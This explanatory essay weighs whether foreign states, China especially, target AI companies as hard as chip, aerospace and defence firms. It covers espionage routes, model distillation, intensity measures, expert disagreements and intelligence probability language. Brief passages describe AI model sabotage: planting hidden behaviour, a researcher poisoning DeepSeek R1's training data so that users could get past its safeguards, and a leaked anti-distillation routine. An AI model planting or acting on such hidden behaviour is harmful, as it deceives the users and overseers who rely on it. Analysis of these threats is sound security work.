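# Do foreign states target AI as intensively as other strategic industries?

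## What it means for a state to target an industry

A state targets an industry when a state actor deliberately tries to gain unauthorised access to the industry's technology, people, data or systems, whether or not the attempt succeeds. A state actor is a government body, or a person or group working on its orders or with its support. The practice is old, and its best-known targets are strategic industries, which governments treat as important to military strength or economic position, such as semiconductors, aerospace, defence and telecoms. Artificial intelligence is now a target too, and American officials warn that foreign states, China above all, are trying to take AI technology. It is less clear whether those states try as hard with AI as they do with chips or jet engines.

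The answer affects where governments and companies direct money and protection. Counterintelligence officers are scarce, and a government that assigns them to a few frontier AI companies (the firms that train the most capable models) takes them away from a much larger number of defence suppliers. For the companies, guarding against a foreign intelligence service slows research, which is worthwhile if such a service is really targeting them. Officials also cite the threat when they argue for export controls and limits on foreign investment, so misjudging it in either direction harms more than the companies themselves.

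American officials are mostly concerned with four states, which want different things. Director of National Intelligence Gabbard (2026) told Congress in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* that China and Russia pose the most persistent cyber threats, and that China aims to displace the United States as the world's AI leader by 2030. North Korea wants money, and its cryptocurrency thefts probably brought in $2 billion in 2025, part of which pays for weapons. Russia seeks goods that sanctions prevent it from buying openly. Gabbard expects Iran's government, if it survives the war that began in 2026, to spend years rebuilding its missile and drone forces. On this account, China has the clearest reason to want AI technology for its own sake.

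### The routes

States obtain foreign technology in several ways, and a single operation often combines two or three of them.

- Network intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer network. In 2009 a Google employee clicked a link in a message and let in the attackers of Operation Aurora, who took parts of the company's source code. The same campaign reached several dozen other firms, from Intel to Morgan Stanley, according to ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a think-tank study of Chinese economic espionage.
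- A recruited insider already works for the victim and passes material out. ITIF describes Xiaorong You, an engineer at Coca-Cola, who agreed to supply a Chinese company with trade secrets on food-packaging coatings that had cost their developers about $120 million. You photographed a computer screen to get round the security measures.
- Hiring and talent programmes offer jobs, grants or titles to people who bring know-how with them. China's Thousand Talents programme asked Yu Long, a researcher at United Technologies, for documents to support his application. American authorities arrested him in 2014 after he tried to fly to China with papers on the engines of the F-22 and F-35 fighters. Recruitment also runs the other way: DCSA (2026), the agency that oversees security at American defence contractors, warns of foreign intelligence services that exploit the contractors' own hiring.
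- Front companies hide who is really buying or employing. A professor at Harbin Engineering University set up an American business, co-opted insiders at a technology company and created a joint venture, all to move restricted maritime technology to China. ODNI (2026), the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies, gives the case in a bulletin.
- Smuggling moves physical goods past export controls, often under a false destination. Two Russians pleaded guilty in 2024 after they bought aviation parts in the United States and declared them bound for countries such as Turkey.
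- Investment can give a foreign partner a contractual right to look inside a firm. Smiths (Harlow), a British maker of aviation components, handed over technical data and trained Chinese engineers under an £8m deal. The Chinese partner then backed out, Computer Weekly reports, and the firm went into administration in 2020.
- Open or paid access covers what anyone may read, attend or buy: patents, conferences, university courses, products. Some of it comes with conditions that forbid copying. In NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the three American security agencies accuse Chinese developers of querying American models in bulk and training their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation.

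Much of this technology transfer is legal, which complicates any comparison between industries. Hannas (2023), in *Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation*, sorted China's methods into legal, illegal and "extralegal". The extralegal methods are a grey area of transfer centres, professional associations and recruiting websites whose legality nobody has checked. For AI, Hannas and Chang judged in 2019 that the main ways the technology moved to China were not illegal. AI researchers published most of their methods in those years, and the leading companies now publish much less. Still, a state that can get what it wants from papers, partnerships and returning students has less need to steal, so a low count of thefts can coincide with a large transfer of technology.

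It can also be unclear who counts as the state. ODNI uses the term non-traditional collector for a businessperson, student or researcher who gathers technology that serves a government's aims without being tasked, trained or paid by its intelligence service. One of its examples is an engineer who pleaded guilty in 2025 to stealing files on missile detection and tracking. The engineer had applied to Chinese talent programmes with proposals to help China build military technology, and so seems to have volunteered rather than been recruited. The distillation campaigns raise the same problem for companies. NSA, CISA and FBI write that the Chinese developers acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that the government ordered or supported them. An analyst who counts every such case as state targeting will therefore report a bigger threat than one who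 looks at the same facts but requires proof of state direction.

### What there is to take

An AI company holds several kinds of property, and most of them have a rough counterpart at a chip maker or an aircraft maker.

| | Frontier AI company | Chip maker | Aircraft maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished product | Model weights | Chips | Engines, airframes, parts |
| Methods | Training methods and code | Process recipes, design software | Engineering drawings, production methods |
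| Data | Training data, experimental results | Test and yield data | Wind-tunnel and flight-test data |
| Hardware behind the product | Designs for AI chips and data centres | Production machinery | Tooling and test rigs |
| What a customer can learn from | Model outputs | Chips to take apart | Aircraft and parts to inspect |
| Staff knowledge | Which approaches work and which failed | How to tune a production line | How to make a part reliably |

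Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), testimony for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, distinguishes weights from trade secrets such as model designs and training techniques. A thief with the necessary computers can use stolen weights immediately, while stolen secrets take further work to exploit. The secrets are also harder to protect because many engineers need them every day.

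RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes those secrets as spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. An employee can give some of them away in a short conversation or by leaving a screen in view. RAND lists 44 ways of attacking them. An earlier study of weights, summarised in Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, listed 38 and set out five levels of security against them. RAND's description of scattered know-how would fit the engineers of a chip plant about as well. The weights are the exception in the table, since neither of the other two industries keeps its finished product in a file that an intruder could copy.

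### Theft, sabotage and access to customers

Some attacks on companies seek business information rather than technology. From 2008, in a campaign that researchers named Night Dragon, intruders searched the networks of American oil companies for details of bids and possible drilling sites. ITIF notes that the Chinese state's exact role remained unknown. Chinese military hackers whom the United States indicted in 2014 had sought a solar manufacturer's correspondence with its lawyers.

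Sabotage aims to damage or corrupt a system. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish two ways to sabotage an AI model. An attacker can make it perform worse, or can plant hidden behaviour in it that serves the attacker's interests. A third kind of attack disables the data centre without altering the model. States have a record of sabotage outside AI, including the Stuxnet worm, which struck Iran's nuclear programme, and the Triton malware, which targeted industrial control systems. Early in 2026, Banerjee and Aarne thought states were unlikely to put much effort into degrading the AI models of the time, but expected that to change as AI became central to weapons. An attacker can also corrupt a model without breaking into anything. A lone security researcher placed text in public code repositories, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and users could then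 get past the model's safeguards.

In other cases, a state breaks into a company only to reach its customers. The Chinese state-backed group Salt Typhoon got into major American broadband providers and, according to Mahmood, used them to spy on politicians and the intelligence agencies. *The Threat*, CPNI's British security guidance for technology investors, lists information on customers and suppliers among the things that states steal. A high number of intrusions at telecoms firms may therefore reflect a state's interest in customers' phone calls, and little interest in how the network equipment works. AI companies hold their users' questions and documents, so an intrusion there could also be aimed at either the users' data or the company's technology.

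### AI as target and AI as tool

News reports often confuse attacks on AI companies with attacks that use AI. Hackers who use a chatbot to help extort money from a hospital are targeting the hospital, while those who send deceptive emails to the chatbot maker's staff are targeting the AI company. Headlines may name the company in both cases, but only the second is relevant to how hard states are trying to get AI technology.

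Many recent official warnings concern the use of AI as a tool. Gabbard's example of AI in cyber operations was an August 2025 extortion campaign against government, health and emergency services and religious institutions. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites analyses by AI companies that show state-associated groups using AI to assist their operations. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) warned in June 2026 that AI was already making intrusions more efficient, according to *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. These warnings may well be right, but they are not evidence that states try to steal AI models.

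A few cases involve both targeting an AI company and using its product. Distillation looks like ordinary use of a product, but its purpose is to take something from the company that made it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese operatives who corrupt an American coding model so that it writes flawed software for banks and defence contractors. The operatives would target the AI company first, then use its model against the banks and contractors.

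### Four measures of intensity

Intensity means how much targeting there is, and analysts can measure it in four ways: as a count of attempts, as a share of all targeting, as a rate per organisation, or as the effort that attackers spend on each target. The measures can disagree. Suppose that a country records 1,000 attempts in a year across all its industries, with these invented figures for two of them:

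| | Aerospace | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the industry | 400 | 5 |
| Count of attempts | 200 | 20 |
| Share of all attempts | 20% | 2% |
| Attempts per firm | 0.5 | 4 |
| Attackers' effort per firm attacked | 3 staff-months | 12 staff-months |

Aerospace leads AI ten to one on count and share, but an AI company faces eight times as many attempts as an aerospace firm, and attackers put four times as much effort into it. A minister dividing a national budget might reasonably look at count and share, and a security chief at one of the five AI firms might look at the per-firm figures. Total effort can still be higher for aerospace. If the attackers went after 150 aerospace firms and all five AI firms, they would spend 450 staff-months on aerospace and 60 on AI.

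The comparison also depends heavily on which firms are counted as part of the industry. If AI includes 1,000 start-ups as well as the five frontier companies, and the country had recorded 80 attempts on those start-ups under software, the count for AI rises to 100 and its share to 10%. But its rate falls to about 0.1 attempts per firm, well below that of aerospace. Count and share always rank industries in the same order within one set of records, but they can move in opposite directions over time. If total attempts double to 2,000 the next year while those on the five frontier companies rise from 20 to 30, the count for those companies grows by half but their share falls from 2% to 1.5%.

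Real figures also include only what somebody noticed. Measures of effort are affected most, since only the attackers know what they spent, but counts are affected too. The security firm FireEye counted 60 network compromises by China-backed groups in early 2013 and fewer than 10 by mid-2016. The fall might have meant restraint or, as Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations cautioned at the time, better concealment. American prosecutors later charged people linked to China's Ministry of State Security over a hacking campaign that, according to ITIF, ran from 2011 to 2018, including the period of the apparent lull.

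## Three answers to the question and the reasons given for them

Nobody sees every attempt at state espionage, so people who study it or sell protection against it rely partly on judgement, and they disagree about AI. Some hold that states now target AI at least as intensively as any other industry. Others think that defence and other long-standing targets still attract more effort, or that AI attracts a different kind of effort, mostly from companies hoping to copy a product. A more cautious answer is that the evidence is not good enough to rank industries. Nearly everyone in the debate, including the sceptics, has a professional or financial stake in it.

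### AI as a first-rank target

The case for ranking AI as the top target starts from China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. A handful of companies, most of them American, hold the models and methods that would help it get there. China also has a long record of taking foreign technology that it could not develop quickly enough. Its intelligence services must therefore be trying hard to get into those companies.

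Adam Meyers, who leads tracking of hacking groups at the American security firm CrowdStrike, argues in nearly those terms. "China intends to achieve global dominance by 2030," he told Insurance Journal (2026), adding that the threat extended beyond the frontier companies to small developers of specialised models. In a June announcement by CrowdStrike (2026), he described Chinese cyberespionage as industrial policy and said that "AI capabilities are the prize adversaries are after". The firm called technology the world's most targeted industry and linked this to the valuable AI that technology firms hold.

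CrowdStrike's summary of the same research is more careful. It says that China wants self-sufficiency in key technologies, "so AI capabilities are likely a high-value target". CrowdStrike infers this from Chinese policy, and the summary gives no example of a Chinese group taking an AI model. One group it describes targeted mail systems that might lead to government communications. The firm also notes that technology had been the most targeted industry for several years, so AI can be only part of the reason for the targeting. CrowdStrike sells protection against intrusions, and technology companies are likely buyers.

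The chief executive of Strider, which sells companies intelligence on state-backed threats, goes further and says that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays the remark from coverage of a Financial Times investigation. If the remark is right, these companies face about as much effort per target as a foreign ministry does. But it covers big technology companies in general and compares them with governments rather than with other industries, so an aircraft maker might get the same treatment.

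The frontier companies act as if they take the threat seriously. Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices, and Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". But companies have legal reasons to list every risk when they warn investors, and a false applicant may only want a salary. CrowdStrike judges that money is the main motive of the North Korean group best known for seeking jobs this way.

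In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" and thought that China was almost certainly targeting companies like his, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. Secrets that valuable and that easy to carry would tempt any intelligence service. Amodei was also asking the American government to help protect them, and valuing them highly helps both that request and the company's standing with investors.

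Other writers start from what AI may soon be able to do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an early and influential version of this argument in 2024. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that AI would become "the #1 priority of every intelligence agency in the world". He argued that the secrets of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would deserve the protection that America gives to the designs of its newest bombers and submarines. He thought China would gain little from stealing the model weights of the day, but that the research methods behind the next generation could be worth as much to it as a computing cluster ten times larger or more.

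Aschenbrenner thought that the Chinese leadership was probably not yet convinced of AGI's importance in 2024, and so was "not yet investing in the most extreme efforts". The chapter therefore supports a forecast of AI's rank as a target better than a claim about its rank at the time. Lawfare noted in 2024 that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund built on the same thesis, which gave the author a financial interest in it.

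Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) rely on a similar forecast in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft set of protections for the highest of RAND's five security levels. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They have in mind mainly a company close to fully automating AI research, and write that states have "strong incentives to acquire such capabilities or prevent rivals from doing so". They want companies to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029. Engineers have to assume some attacker when they design a defence, so the assumption does not show that anyone has mounted such an operation. The contributors include security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, and executives of firms that sell secure hardware and testing. The vendors would gain business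 from the standard, although the AI companies would have to pay for much of it.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue explicitly in *AI Security Priorities* that theft and tampering become more likely as AI systems become "increasingly valuable targets". Several of them work for Irregular, which tests the security of AI companies, and they state that their recommendations could enlarge its market. RAND had independent reviewers check whether this interest had influenced the recommendations.

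Some people believe that China has already penetrated the leading AI companies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, describes all the frontier companies as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). Gladstone advises the American government on AI security, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Aschenbrenner quotes the technology investor Marc Andreessen making much the same claim, though Andreessen called it "my own assumption". An article in War on the Rocks (2025) then drew on Gladstone's work and Amodei's remarks to argue that the threat was already active. The number of people making the claim is therefore a poor guide to how much independent evidence supports it.

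Much of the remaining support also consists of predictions. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* predicts that companies' unreleased models "will become attractive targets" as China narrows the gap. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) considered China "almost certain" to keep using economic espionage, along with lawful methods, to advance its technology. Both predictions are plausible, but neither compares AI with other industries.

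China's ambition and the value of AI are good reasons to expect attempted theft, but weaker reasons to rank AI as the top target, because much the same could be said of other technologies. China also wants advanced chips and jet engines, which very few firms can make. One Dutch company, ASML, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest features on chips. Ranking AI above chips on this reasoning requires evidence that China wants AI more, or that theft would help it more.

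### Other industries first, or a different kind of effort

Google's threat analysts monitor both AI and defence, so they are well placed to compare the two. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that they saw no direct attacks on frontier models during 2025 by the state hacking groups they track. They did see frequent attempts to copy Google's models by distillation, which they attributed to researchers and "private sector entities all over the world". They explain that rivals once had to break into a company's network to get advanced technology, but many AI companies now sell access to their models, which is all that distillation requires.

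In February 2026, the same analysts described a "relentless barrage" of state and criminal operations against defence firms, with China-linked espionage leading in volume, SecurityWeek reported. CybersecAsia carried comments from Luke McNamara, the group's deputy chief analyst, who pointed to attacks on drone developers in Ukraine and "stealthy espionage campaigns" by Chinese groups. Together, the two findings suggest that states put more effort into targeting defence than AI.

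However, that finding covers only attacks on models, so the comparison may miss other ways of targeting an AI company, such as recruiting an engineer or reading the company's email. McNamara also did not claim that defence outranks AI. Google's *How we're helping democracies stay ahead of digital threats* ranks countries rather than industries, and reports that China runs more campaigns against the defence sector than any other state. Google has an interest in how both sectors are portrayed. It builds frontier models, and its customers will be glad to hear that no state has attacked those models, but it also sells threat intelligence and works with defence organisations, which gives it a reason to stress the danger to defence.

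FBI official Rozhavsky has stressed how widely economic espionage now reaches. According to Steptoe's *FBI Warns of Evolving Tactics in Trade Secret Theft and Economic Espionage*, foreign actors have moved beyond the industries traditionally associated with it and target manufacturing processes as well as source code and research data. Attempts on AI could still have risen sharply, but this wider targeting makes it harder to assume that AI has drawn effort away from everything else. The FBI has a budget to defend and Steptoe, a law firm, has clients to advise, so both benefit if more industries feel at risk.

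Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, has given a fuller explanation of why China might not have tried very hard. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a commission that advises Congress on China: "Until recently the motivations for China to steal AI have been limited." American companies are racing to build the most capable systems at almost any cost. Chinese developers, in Lohn's view, are trying to reach as many users as possible with cheap, freely available models that are good enough for most work, which would leave China with less use for the most advanced model.

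China's own restrictions fit this account. It blocks American AI services, and as of April 2026 it had not bought the advanced chips that Washington had recently cleared for sale, apparently to support domestic suppliers. Lohn adds that Chinese leaders have reason to distrust a foreign model even if they can get one. A developer can plant hidden behaviour in a model, and code that leaked from Anthropic in spring 2026 included a routine meant to spoil any model trained to copy Anthropic's product.

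But Lohn does not argue that China has left American AI alone, and calls its incentives "mixed". Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of chips, and the state has encouraged or pressured researchers to move to China. Lohn also thinks the motive for theft is growing. The best models now find software flaws well enough to help an intelligence service. When Lohn testified, Anthropic had not released its Mythos model to the public, so China would have had to steal it to test it. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unrepaired flaws, which a hacker might want more than the model. Lohn's research centre sells no security products, though concern in Washington about China creates demand for its work. Its reading of Chinese motives is an inference from China's behaviour.

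Open models are another reason to doubt that states need to steal AI. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey point out that Chinese companies now publish the weights of models that perform comparably to the closed American ones. They also recall the admission in a leaked 2023 Google memo that the leading developers had "no moat", meaning no lasting advantage over their rivals. Anyone can download an open model, so states have much less reason to steal a closed one if an open one is good enough.

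Their own evidence shows that this argument is weaker for hacking tools. In July 2026 British and American government testers tried the Chinese open model Kimi K3 on 41 real software flaws. The most serious result a model could achieve was to run code of its choosing on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the best closed models did it on about 20 of the 41. An open model may therefore remove the reason to steal a writing assistant but leave a strong reason to steal a hacking tool, where Lohn sees the motive growing. Aschenbrenner had answered a similar objection about published research in 2024 by pointing to the leading companies' growing secrecy.

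Woodward and Rogoyski also suspect that AI companies exaggerate. The companies carry heavy debts and need investors, and the two academics think that some announcements about dangerous AI amount to "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt". They were writing about the dangers of the models, not espionage, but companies could have a similar incentive to exaggerate espionage, because a company looks valuable if spies badly want to get into it. The academics themselves want countries without a frontier company to keep open models as an alternative, and that advice is easier to accept if the American lead looks small.

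*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more political criticism. It calls the story in *Situational Awareness* "performative", arguing that treating AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous rivalry it describes more likely. The essay draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who argued that states failed to remove the great threats of the twentieth century because they put national security ahead of humanity's safety. Governments that expect an espionage race may indeed help to start one. That is a reason to be careful with the claim, but it does not show that the claim is false, and a rivalry that began with an exaggeration would still lead to real espionage.

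### Evidence that may not support a ranking

The main reason given for withholding judgement is that those who publish the findings qualify them. CrowdStrike calls technology the most targeted industry in the world in its announcement, but "one of the most, if not the most" persistently targeted in its summary. The firm bases its figures on "observed targeting patterns", so they depend on which organisations it can observe. Google's finding about frontier models likewise covers only the groups Google tracks and the attacks it noticed.

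A more basic difficulty is how attack statistics classify victims. According to Insurance Journal, CrowdStrike's technology sector covers hardware, IT services, consulting, semiconductors and software, and CrowdStrike did not name the companies attacked. A chip designer and a frontier AI company would therefore be counted together, so the sector's figure cannot show whether states target AI as intensively as chips.

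Companies and governments may hold better evidence than they publish. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports as the second most important priority for AI security. This ranking suggests that each company still sees mainly its own incidents. A company that discovers a theft may also keep quiet to avoid alarming customers or investors, and an intelligence agency may do the same to hide how it found out.

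None of these compilers concludes that a ranking is impossible, and CrowdStrike publishes one. That conclusion is inferred from their caveats, and is reasonable given the public evidence. The compilers also benefit from including caveats. A hedge protects a security firm if its claim turns out to be wrong, and experts who call for more information-sharing may hope to run or supply the systems that do it. Withholding judgement also doesn't help a government decide where to assign its counterintelligence officers this year, and the government will favour some industries over others whether or not anyone can justify the order.

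### Where the answers part

Four disagreements separate these positions, and evidence could narrow each of them.

- **What the counts measure.** CrowdStrike reports heavy state activity against technology firms, and Google reports no state attacks on frontier models. Both can be right, since an intruder at a technology firm may want its customers' emails. People who rank AI first tend to treat the technology sector as a stand-in for AI, while sceptics look for attempts on AI itself. The two camps often have different measures in mind as well. The designers of the SL5 standard worry about how much a state might spend on one company, whereas analysts of defence espionage usually describe the volume of campaigns.

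- **What silence about theft means.** The Harris brothers and Andreessen believe that China has got in without being caught. Lohn's account explains a lack of known thefts by a lack of motive. Skilled spies and absent spies leave the same public record, so silence alone cannot decide between them. It would mean more if investigators had searched the companies' networks thoroughly and found nothing.

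- **Whether copying by companies counts as state action.** Mahmood told Congress that Chinese developers' successes belong in the context of a "state-backed campaign". America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the group for which Mahmood testified, maintains that the developers act with the support of the party's security apparatus. Google attributes the copying that it saw to private firms and researchers around the world. Lohn adds that it is uncertain whether such copying breaks American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage. The answer determines how much of the activity that AI companies have reported belongs in a ranking.

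- **What stolen AI is worth.** Amodei and Aschenbrenner think that a short description of a method can save a rival enormous sums. Woodward and Rogoyski see little lasting advantage to take, and Lohn doubts that China has needed the most capable models for the race it is running. The value may also depend on the use, since a state that wants a cheap assistant for its civil servants can download one, while a state that wants the best tool for breaking into networks may still have to steal it.

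## How governments and security firms assess the threat

Intelligence agencies and security firms produce most of the public evidence on state espionage, but outsiders rarely see the material behind it. Readers can still learn how the analysts work and how much they are claiming.

### From priorities to publication

Policymakers' priorities shape official assessments. The American government keeps its detailed intelligence priorities secret, but the order of topics in its public assessment gives some idea of them. According to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), Gabbard told the Senate in March 2026 that the year's assessment followed "the structure of priorities laid out in the National Security Strategy", the president's statement of security policy. The assessment therefore opens with drug trafficking, migration and terrorism,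 and reaches AI on page 12.

Agencies then collect information by intercepting messages, recruiting informants, reading scientific papers and taking reports from companies. American law restricts what they can monitor inside private American networks, so they may learn of an attempt on an AI company only if the company notices it and tells them.

Analysts judge whether a state could carry out an operation (capability), whether it wants to (intent) and whether the target leaves it a way in (opportunity). The Salt Typhoon intrusions at American telecoms firms are good evidence of China's capability. People with those skills could try the same at an AI company, a chip designer or an aircraft maker, so capability does not show which industry a state would choose. Opportunity varies with each company's defences and with how much it sells or publishes openly.

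Intent is usually the hardest of the three to establish. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates for much of the Cold War, explained why in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 American analysts had to estimate whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. The answer might have been a fact they knew only imperfectly, or it might not have existed yet because the Soviet leaders "had not yet reached a binding decision". An analyst who asks whether China will try to steal a particular AI model may face the same problem.

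The agencies must also agree on a text. In Kent's account, the Office drafted an estimate from the agencies' written contributions, about twenty regional experts worked on the draft, and a senior board oversaw the near-final version. The National Intelligence Council, part of ODNI, now does this work with all the agencies. Coordination catches mistakes but also favours wording that nobody objects to.

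Finally, officials decide what to publish. Congress requires an annual public assessment, but the public version is incomplete. In the 2026 edition, the council offers policymakers "additional information in a classified setting". If the public version omits a subject, the agencies may have found nothing, or they may be protecting a source.

### Probability and confidence

Kent's essay is best known for describing a misunderstanding. The 1951 estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant a chance of about 65%, but then discovered that colleagues who had approved the phrase had in mind anything from 20% to 80%.

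American agencies went on using such words loosely for decades. After the attacks of September 2001 and a badly mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons in 2002, Congress passed a law that required checks on how analysts express uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203 followed in 2007. The version in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives each term a range:

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
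|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from probability and describes how well supported a judgement is, based on factors including the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the subject. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. An analyst with one informant of doubtful reliability might call a theft "likely" but have low confidence in that judgement. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

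The scale helps only if writers use it and readers know it. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) reports that official lists of probability words vary greatly and that researchers have tested only a few. The United Nations climate panel, for example, uses "likely" for anything above 66%. A former analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalled in The Cipher Brief that only "a tiny percentage" used the directive's framework. Analysts preferred plain words such as "likely" because they found them more effective than percentages. An American official who says "likely" may therefore be using the word more loosely than the table suggests.

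### Awareness and direction

In their September 2026 advisory on distillation, NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese AI companies of copying American models "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they meant "likely" in the directive's sense, they put the probability that the government knew at 55% to 80%, but they state the copying itself as fact.

It is unclear whether they meant it in that sense. The directive covers the intelligence agencies, which include the NSA and part of the FBI but not CISA, and it exempts purely law enforcement information. Neither the advisory's summary nor its attribution section gives a probability scale or a level of confidence. The attribution section also makes a slightly different claim, that China's AI sector as a whole turned to distillation "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". Officials could know that an industry relies on a technique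 without knowing about any one company's campaign. The agencies do not specify in either passage which part of the government knew or when it found out.

A government that knows of a practice may ignore it, permit it, pay for it or order it. Payment or orders would make the companies state actors, but knowledge alone would not. Because a government that orders a campaign also knows about it, the probability that it ordered the campaign can't exceed the probability that it knew, and may be much lower. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a government knows of such copying, and that a government that knows has ordered it in one case out of five. The probability that the government ordered it is then 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%, which is "very unlikely" on the directive's scale. The one-in-five figure is invented, but calculating the probability of an order from the probability of awareness requires such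 a figure, and the agencies do not provide one.

*U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the trade publication SecureWorld, describes government awareness as an inference, "a meaningfully different claim than state-sponsored operation". News coverage can lose this distinction. The headline of Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) attributes the attempted theft to the state, although the article names the companies and keeps the agencies' qualification. In March, Defense One had also described an August 2025 extortion campaign as "China-run", although Gabbard, whose testimony it was reporting, had blamed only "cyber actors".

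### The 2026 assessment and a Dutch comparison

AI is far more prominent in ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) than in the assessments of the previous two years, as Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) pointed out. But the 2026 assessment deals with AI almost entirely as something that states use. Armed forces have used it in recent conflicts to help choose targets and speed up decisions, and it could help to design weapons, support cyber operations and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous.

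ODNI calls China the most capable competitor in AI and attributes its progress to "its sizeable talent pool, extensive datasets, government funding, and burgeoning global partnerships". The assessment does not mention theft from AI companies. Its section on cyber threats names China as the most active and persistent threat to government, private-sector and critical-infrastructure networks, but does not break down the private sector by industry. Its closest reference to technology theft is a remark that North Korean hackers spy to fill gaps in their country's weapons programmes. It discusses semiconductors only as a technology that several countries want to produce at home and as a supply that a war over Taiwan could interrupt. ODNI does not compare industries as targets, so its assessment is not evidence for or against AI being the top target.

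The previous year's edition, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2025), was more direct about theft. It accused China of stealing "hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property" from companies on three continents, and listed theft, cyber operations, talent recruitment and sanctions evasion among the ways China was speeding up its technological progress. It named advanced energy, AI, biotechnology, quantum information science and semiconductors among China's priorities, but did not rank these five sectors either.

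That passage is missing from the 2026 edition, and ODNI gives no reason. Under ODNI's own standards, analysts should point out changes of judgement in regular publications, but the omission doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's judgement changed. The passage may have been dropped because the new edition is organised mostly by theme, while the old one took each rival country in turn. The new edition also mentions that Beijing wants "a productive, stable economic relationship" with the United States, and officials may have seen little use in repeating an accusation of theft while the two governments were improving relations.

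The omission does not show that nothing was happening. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI said the first distillation campaigns had begun by late 2024. Fox News reported that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of large-scale copying in a memo to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026, about a month before the assessment came out.

The Dutch civilian intelligence service, the AIVD, says China has for years tried "covertly and illegally" to acquire knowledge from Dutch companies and research institutions, and that the threat "both broadened and deepened in 2025", DutchNews.nl reported from the presentation of the service's annual report. The service gave quantum technology and semiconductors as examples of the knowledge targeted and warned that China attracts Western researchers to bring knowledge back, according to Erasmus Magazine's *AIVD continues to warn about knowledge theft* (2026).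 A year earlier, it had included AI in a longer list of technologies that China wanted to dominate, alongside quantum computing, robotics, agricultural technology and pharmaceuticals, CISO Community (2025) reported.

The Netherlands has ASML and strong quantum research but no frontier AI company, so the Dutch service would mostly see attempts on chips and quantum technology even if China wanted AI more. Its findings therefore don't show that China has lost interest in AI. American agencies have the opposite bias because most frontier AI companies are in the United States. China rejects the Dutch findings altogether. In MLex's *China slams Dutch security report as baseless, rejects espionage claims* (2026), a Chinese embassy spokesperson calls the report "filled with inaccuracies" and describes China as a victim of cyberattacks too.

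### How a security firm names a culprit

A company that discovers an intruder often hires a security firm to investigate. The investigators record the malware, the addresses of the servers that controlled it, when the intruders were active and which files they opened. They compare this evidence with earlier cases and group overlapping cases under one name. At this stage they can say that the same people probably attacked several companies, but not who those people are.

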